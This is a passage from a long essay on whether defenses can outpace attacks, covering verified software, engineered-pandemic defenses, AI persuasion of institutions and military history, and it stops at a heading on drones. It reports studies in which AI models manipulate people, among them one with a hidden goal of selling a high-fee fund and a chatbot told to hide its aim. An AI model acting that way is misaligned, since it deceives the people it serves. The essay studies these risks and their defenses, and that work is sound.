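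Buterin argues that neither exception matters to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive." He is probably right about the second, at least where the owners of critical systems will pay for proofs. The first is harder to dismiss. A hospital's drug pump has to follow nurses' commands, allow unusual doses in emergencies and accept updates from its maker. An attacker who steals a nurse's password, or tricks the maker's staff into approving a false update, can misuse the pump even though its code works as specified. Klein and colleagues accept this limit, writing that security depends on the whole system, including the people in it.

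Hardware creates another gap. Rowhammer works even against correct programs, and other attacks use side channels, where a machine's physical behavior reveals information. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. The check takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. The program could leak the password this way even if it provably accepts only the right one. seL4's proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing because its model of the hardware doesn't capture it.

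Buterin agrees that hardware will need much higher standards. He wants manufacturers to make critical chips in a way that others can verify, and he thinks AI will make this easier. But better chips don't help a water plant that still runs 20-year-old machines.

### Perfect software or a verified core

Flawless software is an unrealistic goal. Most programs have no complete specification, and even perfect parts can combine badly. Suppose a door unlocks whenever the fire alarm sounds, and anyone can set off the alarm from the street. Both devices may work as their makers intended, yet together they let a burglar in. A keynote abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit notes that, in verified software generally, each component can behave as proven while the whole system stays unpredictable.

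A small verified core that attackers can't take over is much more realistic. In the drug pump, a kernel like seL4 could keep the display separate from the part that controls the dose, so an attacker who hacked the display couldn't change the dose directly. The engineers would have to set this up correctly, because the kernel can't protect the dose controller if someone has given the display permission to alter it. They could then verify that the controller never exceeds a fixed amount per hour, even if an attacker logs in with a stolen password. But doctors would have to choose that limit well, and an attacker could still do harm by switching the pump off.

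Verification could permanently end the danger from flaws in such a core's own code, which ordinary patching can't do. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, a bigger budget or a smarter AI won't help an attacker. The attacker would have to break an assumption instead, for example by discovering another physical weakness like Rowhammer or by bribing an engineer, so defenders will have to keep watching the hardware and the people around the core.

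Nobody has shown that this is enough against a well-funded attacker. seL4 has a long record, but it doesn't show how many hostile states have tried to break in, and xv6 is a teaching system. If proofs become as cheap as the xv6 project suggests, the harder task may be installing verified controllers in power and water plants that go years without ordinary patches.

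## Defending against engineered pandemics

Software makers can protect millions of machines by copying a repair onto them almost for free, but nobody can protect people from a virus that way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine against it within days. Regulators didn't authorize the first widely tested vaccines until December, because testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Health workers then had to give billions of doses individually.

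A pathogen also copies itself, so one release can infect millions without further work by the attacker. Some computer worms spread this way too, but a company can unplug its machines for a day, while people have to keep breathing. Nobody can redesign human lungs the way Mozilla redesigned the part of Firefox that intruders kept abusing.

These are the main reasons many people consider biology harder to defend than software. otto.barten and Martin rated biology the domain that most favors attackers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, worries most about biological weapons, partly because they are so hard to defend against. Both views are judgments rather than measurements. Defenders also have some advantages, because pathogens have only a few ways into the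 body and attackers need laboratory skill and materials.

### How much skill AI can replace

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can make up for a lack of skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could not use AI.

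Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

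The trial was a weak test because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, therefore claims in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* only "some confidence there was not a large effect."

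AI looks much more helpful in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The usual explanation for the gap is that people learn laboratory work by watching and practicing, and both groups in the trial did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. If wrong advice explains much of the gap, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

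The trial also can't show how much AI helps people with some training, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory either. Automation may eventually replace some of the manual skill. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

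A lack of skill only keeps out amateurs in any case, since a hostile state can hire trained biologists.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can refuse dangerous orders. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening keeps materials from attackers but doesn't make anyone harder to infect, so it is not hardening in the strict sense.

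Screening works best against threats that resemble known ones. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The study didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before it was published, according to the Hindustan Times. Like other software, screening software needs someone to keep finding and fixing its gaps.

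Until recently, American DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains that suppliers who skip the checks may win orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Life scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check customers, use screening software that a government institute has tested, and report suspicious orders. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that the screening software hasn't authorized. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

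The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover buyers without federal money. NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover machines that laboratories already own. Drew Endy of Stanford, in the same article, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he isn't sure that the government institute will get enough money to do its part.

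The rules may still have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Supporters of screening don't expect it to stop everyone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening work. By 2030, the charity wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because an attacker would look for the remaining suppliers, it also wants to make those hard to identify. It acknowledges that advances in technology could make screening less reliable than it had hoped, in which case it would give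 screening lower priority.

### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past these barriers, people have to notice the outbreak before they can respond. An ordinary PCR test looks for a genetic sequence that its designers already know, so it will miss a new virus. Untargeted sequencing can detect an unknown pathogen because it reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as a city's sewage, and software searches the results for anything unfamiliar or suddenly more common.

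A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up a tiny part of the genetic material there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one genetic fragment in 100 million comes from the virus, and that a laboratory needs to see 100 such fragments to notice it. The laboratory must then read 10 billion fragments. If it reads ten times as many, it can notice the virus when only one person in 10,000 is infected, but if cases double every three days, this gives people only about ten more days to act.

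AI may help interpret the results. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a *Wired* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Some cities and airports already sequence sewage, but coverage is far from worldwide, and an attacker could release a pathogen where there is no monitoring.

### Cleaner air and better masks

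Cleaner air protects people even before anyone has noticed an outbreak or identified the pathogen. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light disables airborne microbes. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates the skin or eyes, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on.

If a room's supply of clean air rises from three roomfuls an hour to twelve, the amount of virus in the air falls to roughly a quarter. Far-ultraviolet lamps can do much more in a laboratory. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps cut the number in the air by more than 98 percent.

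Results in real buildings are less impressive so far. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older form of germicidal ultraviolet light in Australian care homes. Their main comparison showed no clear drop in respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis found a drop of about 12 percent. Residents could still infect each other at close range or in places without lamps. The result is a reason not to assume that a 98 percent drop in germs means a 98 percent drop in infections, though it doesn't show that better air is useless.

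Few buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps, and researchers are still studying the ozone they produce. Ventilation standards for outbreaks exist, but most owners don't have to meet them. The main obstacles are cost and regulation, so protecting buildings is easier than inventing a cure for an unknown disease.

Masks also work against unknown airborne pathogens. A certified N95 respirator catches at least 95 percent of test particles, whatever they contain, though air can leak in around a poor seal. Reusable rubber respirators often seal better and can last for months, so a government could store enough for everyone who runs the power grid, water supply and hospitals. Those workers could keep these essential services running even if the outbreak continued.

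A mask, unlike a filter in the ceiling, protects people only when they wear it. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of cloth and surgical masks in about 600 Bangladeshi villages. Their campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent, and Covid infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. Masks would help less against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, because nobody would know to put one on.

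### Vaccines in time

Scientists usually can't design a vaccine for a specific pathogen until they have identified it. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have one ready within 100 days of that point. This would be about three times as fast as for Covid, but still slow compared with an uncontrolled outbreak. If infections double every week, 1,000 become about 16 million in 14 weeks.

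AI can speed up vaccine design, but for Covid the design took only days. AI would save much more time if it shortened safety trials or helped factories make doses faster. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on both vaccines and safeguards against misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts its funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gronvall argues that governments should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, because these help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

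The table compares these defenses.

| Defense | Works against an unknown pathogen? | Main weakness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly, if it resembles a known one | Many buyers and countries aren't covered |
| Tests for known sequences | No | Someone must identify the pathogen first |
| Untargeted sequencing | Yes, once enough people are infected | Few sampling sites, and no protection by itself |
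| Filters, ventilation and far-ultraviolet light | Yes, if it spreads through the air | Few buildings have enough |
| Respirators | Yes, if it spreads through the air | People must have them and know when to wear them |
| Vaccines made for one pathogen | Not until scientists identify it | Testing, manufacturing and delivery take months |

### What the defenses add up to

Buterin estimates that three measures would together cut transmission ten- to twentyfold. He attributes a fourfold cut to better air, a threefold cut to people learning at once that they are infected and staying home, and a 1.5-fold cut to a general boost to the immune system, which multiply to an 18-fold cut. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of around 15 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower that to about 0.83, so even measles would die out, because each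 case would cause fewer than one new case on average.

He offers the three factors as rough guesses and gives no source for them. They also describe a world in which the defenses reach everyone. Suppose instead that they cover only a share c of all transmissions. The rest happen as before, so the reproduction number is:

15 × (1 − c + c ÷ 18)

This falls below 1 only when c reaches about 99 percent. The table shows the same illustrative calculation for less contagious diseases. A starting number of 3 is close to common estimates for the original strain of Covid.

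| Starting number | With full coverage | With 90 percent coverage | Coverage needed to get below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.45 | About 71 percent |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.9 | About 88 percent |
| 15 | 0.83 | 2.25 | About 99 percent |

Buterin's defenses could therefore stop something like early Covid even if nearly three in ten transmissions escaped them. To stop something like measles, they would have to cover almost every transmission. They couldn't stop a pathogen with a basic reproduction number above 18 even if they covered every transmission.

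Partial coverage still helps a lot. With a reproduction number of 15, one case leads to about 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection. With 2.25, it leads to about 58. The outbreak still grows, but people have much more time to make a vaccine. A perfect vaccine would also need to reach only about 56 percent of people to stop the disease, instead of the 93 percent it would need to reach without the other defenses.

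Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each defense works equally well on whatever the others let through, but they may all fail in the same places. Suppose one transmission in ten happens between people who live together, where filters and staying home don't help and only the stronger immune system does. Even with full coverage, only the other nine in ten transmissions get the full 18-fold reduction. The reproduction number is then 15 × (0.9 ÷ 18 + 0.1 ÷ 1.5), or 1.75, so the outbreak grows.

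In an earlier essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might once have been five times worse than Covid but disappears within two months. Most people rely on filtered air, and only 60 percent need to Mask up when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. His own factors make this possible for some diseases. If filters everywhere cut the number of people each case infects from 6 to 1.5, and 60 percent of people then cut their share of transmission to a third, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If the disease starts at 15, the same measures only reduce the number to 2.25, and it keeps spreading.

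This suggests prioritizing defenses that don't depend on people's cooperation. A building owner who installs good filters protects everyone inside, including those who ignore every warning, and the same filters will work against later attackers who use a different airborne pathogen. But installing filters widely takes a very large building program, and governments tend to let pandemic funding lapse between outbreaks. Filters also don't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects, or diseases that attack crops.

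### Mirror life

Leading biologists considered the available defenses against one threat, mirror bacteria, and concluded that nobody should build them. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists who study this generally think it would take at least another decade.

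In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while meeting little resistance. The immune system recognizes many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and it would often fail to recognize mirror molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells.

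Most of the defenses in this section would help only a little against mirror bacteria. Some existing antibiotics might work on infected people, but nobody could treat every forest and wild animal. Filters would protect people indoors, but the bacteria would still spread through soil and water. A vaccine might be weak because it relies on the immune system, which the bacteria could escape. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

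Buterin doubts that mirror life could bring a sudden victory, and he thinks it is intuitively much clearer how to defend against it. He may be right about the speed, but he doesn't describe the defense. Adamala and colleagues worry less about speed than about bacteria that would spread through ecosystems and that nobody could ever remove. An AI that wanted to keep the living world intact would have good reason not to release them, but an attacker who didn't care about that might be willing to wait for them to spread.

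Mirror life may be the closest real candidate for one of Bostrom's black balls, though its danger is a prediction that nobody can safely test. Restraint is unusually easy in this case because the technology doesn't exist yet, few laboratories could work toward it, and people would give up little by stopping, since researchers can still make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell. But a moratorium works only while people obey it, and better tools for biology will probably make more people able to break it. Unless someone finds a defense that works both indoors and outdoors, the restraint will have to be permanent.

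## Protecting institutions and public judgment

A moratorium on mirror life lasts only while governments want it, so an attacker who can't beat a defense may try to persuade people to give it up. This is why Buterin's third condition for a defended world was that no attacker controls information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Hardening a government, court, company or electorate means changing how it gets information and makes decisions so that deception fails. For example, a bank is harder to defraud if it calls clients back before moving their money instead of trusting a familiar voice.

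### Four ways to attack an institution

An attacker can persuade the public, impersonate someone people trust, flood a public process, or manipulate the few people who decide.

Covert persuasion by AI has already happened on a small scale. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich revealed that they had secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether the comments could change members' minds.

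Impersonation is more common. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how thieves took $3.8 million from one man with the help of a fake version of Singapore's prime minister on a Zoom call. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that 41 percent of corporate security chiefs had seen attempts to deceive an employee by phone in the past year. The figure doesn't measure how many callers used AI.

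Fake comments could flood a public process even before today's AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can now make every fake comment different, so staff can't discard them as copies. The curl project stopped taking security reports for a month in 2026, which suggests that a flood of submissions can close a process even when the senders mean no harm.

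Attackers can steal large sums by deceiving one powerful person, as happened at Fideuram, an Italian private bank. According to Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays a Reuters report, the bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from the parent company's chief executive and asked for help with an urgent foreign transaction. A caller then confirmed the request using an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice. The chairman had the finance department send about €95 million abroad, and the bank has recovered a little over half.

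### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far, with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

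The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more if they did well against the AI. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the increase of about 7 pence achieved by canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

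The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. People were nearly as likely to suspect a truthful partner of lying as an untruthful one.

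These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, found that about 40 percent of the effect it measured remained after one month.

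### What the experiments leave out

A single conversation in spring may therefore matter little by an autumn election. But an AI companion could talk to someone every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they didn't test repeated exposure. Their study therefore doesn't show whether ten conversations would move a person ten times as far as one, or hardly any further.

The participants also heard only one side. In a real election each party can use AI, and their efforts may largely cancel out. Equal access might not ensure this, because the companies supplying the AI could decide which positions it will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

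Outside an experiment, most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger who has contacted them, and they may trust a friend more than any chatbot. A change in attitude also doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior too, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effect on what people think can be a poor guide to its effect on what they do.

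The experiments show that AI can beat skilled people in a fair contest for someone's attention, but not that it can talk a country into giving up its defenses. That would take lasting influence over people who also hear from opponents.

### Warnings and labels

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label saying so on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label probably failed because at least 98 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

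Another group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and the shift fell to 6.3 points. This large reduction depends on the chatbot's owner disclosing the instructions honestly, which a hostile state wouldn't do.

A general warning avoids this problem because it doesn't need the attacker's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told Americans before a political conversation that someone can instruct an AI to persuade them and that it may present facts selectively. In two not-yet-peer-reviewed experiments with 3,208 people, such warnings cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Both kinds of warning may wear off once people have seen them many times.

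Warnings may also work less well on questions of fact. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. That is useful when the AI's evidence is true. But people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so an attacker who invents plausible evidence might also persuade people who have been warned.

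### An AI adviser for everyone

Buterin proposes stronger help than a warning: an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person, and points out manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumors on the user's phone. He argues that a superintelligent persuader would then face a person assisted by an AI only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

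In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They asked 120 people to make decisions with an AI's help, such as which of three funds to invest in. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund. Some participants also had a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings.

The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time when people faced it alone and 30.4 percent when they had an adviser. In simulations where other AIs played the people, most of the benefit came from having any adviser at all: the rate was 34.7 percent with no adviser, 13.5 percent with a weak one, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator.

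This supports Buterin's claim that a weaker adviser can help, but "neutralize" would be too strong, because the manipulator still won three times in ten. The decisions also had better and worse answers that the adviser could work out, and the AIs were ordinary models from 2026. A superintelligent persuader might find an argument whose flaw the adviser can't see, or it might target the adviser itself. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that persuasive text on an unrelated topic can change how an AI agent later does its work, though the effect was uneven and not always statistically significant.

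Advisers also raise false alarms. When the first AI was honest, the adviser's warnings reduced good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If wrongly rejecting an honest suggestion does as much harm as a successful manipulation, the adviser is worth having only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. If a manipulation does 20 times as much harm, one in 80 is enough. Such an adviser therefore makes more sense for approving bank transfers than for choosing a restaurant.

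People would probably need the AI adviser permanently. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot it themselves.

### Checks that don't depend on good judgment

Some defenses work even when the person is fooled. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to a fake login page since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. A key responds only to the real website, so an employee who believes the fake page still can't give the thief a working login. Google reported this record itself, but it is about as close as defenses against deception have come to making a kind of attack reliably fail.

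No such key exists for a phone call from the boss, so the best substitute is to check through a channel the caller didn't choose. Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) reports Interpol's advice to hang up and call back on a number you already trust. Fideuram's chairman got a second opinion, but it came from the attackers. Seeing more people on a call doesn't help either. Dhanaraj, in *The key to spotting a deepfake?*, a sponsored article, describes a finance director who came close to losing almost $500,000 of his company's money in 2025 after a video meeting in which impostors posed as the whole management team.

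Digital signatures can extend this kind of check to documents and videos. If a ministry signs a video with a secret key, anyone can confirm that the ministry issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the minister is telling the truth. If people came to distrust everything unsigned, they might ignore a real video from a witness who was afraid to sign it.

An agency could guard against flooding by accepting only one comment per person. Buterin favors zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they hold a government ID without revealing whose it is. This would stop one student from posing as a million citizens, but a company could still pay thousands of real citizens to submit comments its AI wrote.

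Community Notes deals with false claims that are already spreading. Because users from opposing camps have to approve each note, one faction can't easily control the system. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note cut later reposts by about 46 percent, but cut total reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Notes also can't reach a private conversation with a chatbot.

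Buterin also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, so that no single persuader reaches everyone. He gives no measurements of the effect. More varied sources should help against someone who captures one large platform, but less against an AI that can hold a separate conversation with each person.

### Whether to protect the decision-makers first

Buterin accepts that not everyone will have a good adviser soon, but he thinks protecting the key decision-makers may be enough if events move quickly. A government could equip a few thousand officials faster than a whole population.

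But if defenders protect only a few people, attackers can target those few and spend months studying each one. The chairman of Fideuram had a bank's resources behind him and still believed the call. Officials also depend on assistants who write their briefings and on voters who can replace them. If an attacker persuades the voters, even a well-advised minister may lose the next election.

Protecting officials works better when none of them can act alone. Suppose an attacker has a 30.4 percent chance of fooling an official who has an AI adviser, as in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. If three such officials must approve a decision and the attacker must fool each one separately, the chance falls to about 3 percent. For three officials without advisers, it would be about 28 percent. But if all three read the same false briefing or use the same AI, the chance may stay close to 30 percent.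 The officials therefore need different sources and advisers, which makes decisions slower and more expensive.

This suits a bank transfer or a missile launch, where a few people approve a specific action, but it doesn't protect an election, where the public decides.

### Why an electorate can't be patched

The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel could write down exactly what it should do, but there is no agreed specification for an electorate. If an AI persuades a million people to support a new tax, some will call it manipulation and others will call it a good argument. Even the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment could be seen as money lost to a successful attack or as help for children.

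The AI adviser had the same difficulty. It helped least in a hiring exercise, where the drop in successful manipulation wasn't statistically significant. When the first AI was honest, the adviser too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice.

Without a specification, whoever runs a defense also decides what counts as an attack. A government that can delete manipulative posts can delete criticism and call it manipulation. Honest officials can also do damage. If platforms had removed everything that contradicted the World Health Organization early in the Covid pandemic, they would have removed correct warnings that the virus spreads through the air. Community Notes and personal advisers are safer in this respect because they add information and leave the original message in place.

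Institutions also have to stay open to persuasion. Engineers can protect a machine by cutting off nearly all its inputs, but a court has to consider new evidence to do its job. Courts and democracies rely partly on correcting mistakes afterward, through appeals and new elections. This works well against an attacker who fools them once, as long as someone still has the power to reverse the mistake.

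## Past periods when defense had the advantage

Nobody has lived in a world where attacks on software or attempts to start a pandemic reliably fail, so we can't observe how long such a world would last. But there have been several periods in military history when attackers had great trouble winning, and most of those periods ended.

Past periods when defense had the advantage are an imperfect guide to AI-era attacks. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, counts an attack as successful if it takes and holds territory, as does much of the writing on the subject. But a hacker can shut down a hospital without occupying it, and a terrorist with a virus may not even want to survive.

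### Stone castles

From about 1100 until the 1400s, a lord with a good stone castle could hold off a much larger army. Attackers could dig under the walls or hurl stones at them, but they often had to starve the defenders out. In 1266 an English royal army besieged Kenilworth Castle for about six months before hunger and disease forced the rebels inside to surrender. Van Evera adds that armies were small because they relied on knights with expensive horses, so a fort could stop them more easily.

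Better guns ended this advantage. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, he brought mobile siege guns that fired iron balls, and he reached Naples by the following February. On the way, his army reportedly needed only eight hours to take Monte San Giovanni, a castle that had supposedly once held out for seven years.

Historians disagree about how sudden the change was. French guns had already helped drive the English out of Normandy in 1449 and 1450, and many Italian towns opened their gates to Charles VIII for political reasons. Castles probably declined gradually, so their owners would have had decades of warning.

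### Angled fortresses

Italian engineers began designing fortifications to withstand cannon even before Charles arrived. They built low, thick walls backed with earth, which absorbed cannonballs instead of shattering, and added arrow-shaped platforms called bastions that stuck out from the wall. Round towers left a patch of ground at their base that defenders couldn't hit. Bastions removed this blind spot because gunners on one could fire along the face of the next.

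This design spread across Europe in the 1500s and remained important for more than 250 years. It didn't make attacks reliably fail, though. Ostend, in what is now Belgium, held out for over three years from 1601 and then fell. The French engineer Vauban later developed a system of trenches that let attackers approach under cover, and in 1673 he captured Maastricht in less than three weeks. A fortress mainly delayed attackers until a friendly army could arrive. It was also expensive. Siena ran out of money before finishing its new walls, had little left to pay soldiers, and surrendered in 1555.

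Van Evera thinks larger armies, rather than better guns, restored the attacker's advantage. Eighteenth-century armies stayed close to their supplies, partly because hired soldiers tended to desert if their officers sent them out to find food. After 1792, revolutionary France raised huge armies of citizens, who were more loyal than hired soldiers. These armies could leave a few troops to watch a fortress while the rest marched past it, finding food along the way.

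After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Europe's monarchs gave up mass armies, their best means of attack, because these armies depended on popular government and encouraged it. As a result, defense regained its advantage for about 40 years, even though fortifications had not improved. European states returned to mass armies later in the century.

Historians still argue about why armies grew. Geoffrey Parker attributed much of the growth to the angled fortress, which took many more soldiers to surround. John Lynn gave more weight to the growing population and wealth of states. If Parker is right, these fortresses helped create the large armies that eventually bypassed them.

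### The trenches of 1914 to 1918

On the Western Front in the First World War, machine guns, fast-firing rifles, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came. If attackers broke through, the defenders could bring in reserves by train, while the attackers had to advance on foot across ruined ground. In the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, the French had three times as many men and guns as the Germans in that sector and still failed to break through.

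Army size also mattered. Van Evera points out that large armies help the attacker only until they can cover a whole frontier. Once they can, attackers can't go around them. This closely resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's offensive-then-defensive scaling. On the much longer Eastern Front, where the same weapons covered the ground more thinly, armies still advanced and retreated over long distances.

Generals attacked even when they knew that defense was strong. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, the German commander Erich von Falkenhayn planned the Battle of Verdun in 1916 to seize high ground and lure the French into counterattacks. He expected to put five Frenchmen out of action for every two Germans. The two sides suffered similar losses, more than 700,000 men in all.

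By 1918 attackers had found better methods. German storm troops advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire and made the largest gains since the first month of the war, though they failed to take Paris or the railway at Amiens. The Allies then used tanks and attacked at many points in turn, instead of launching one huge attack after days of shelling that warned the defenders.

It is hard to say how much these methods affected the outcome of the war, because by the summer of 1918 Germany was also short of food and soldiers, and more than a million Americans had reached France. The trenches might have held for longer if both sides had still had enough soldiers to defend them.

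### The Maginot Line

In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a chain of concrete forts facing Germany. The line worked where it was strong, and none of its largest forts had fallen to a direct attack when France signed an armistice in June 1940. But Germany had sent its main force through the hilly Ardennes forest, north of the strongest section, and crossed the Meuse River at Sedan within four days.

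Garfinkel and Dafoe note that cost seems to have been a significant reason France didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border. They think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much, since France could then have closed the gap.

Tactics also mattered. Germany put nearly all its tanks in ten divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France spread many of its own among slower units. Van Evera calls this an innovation that few people outside Germany recognized. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that the German army had no settled doctrine of this kind and that improvisation and luck mattered much more. Others argue that the Line did its job, which was to push the fighting into Belgium and save soldiers for a battle there. In their view, France's mistake was sending its best reserves too far north to respond at Sedan.

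### Drones in Ukraine

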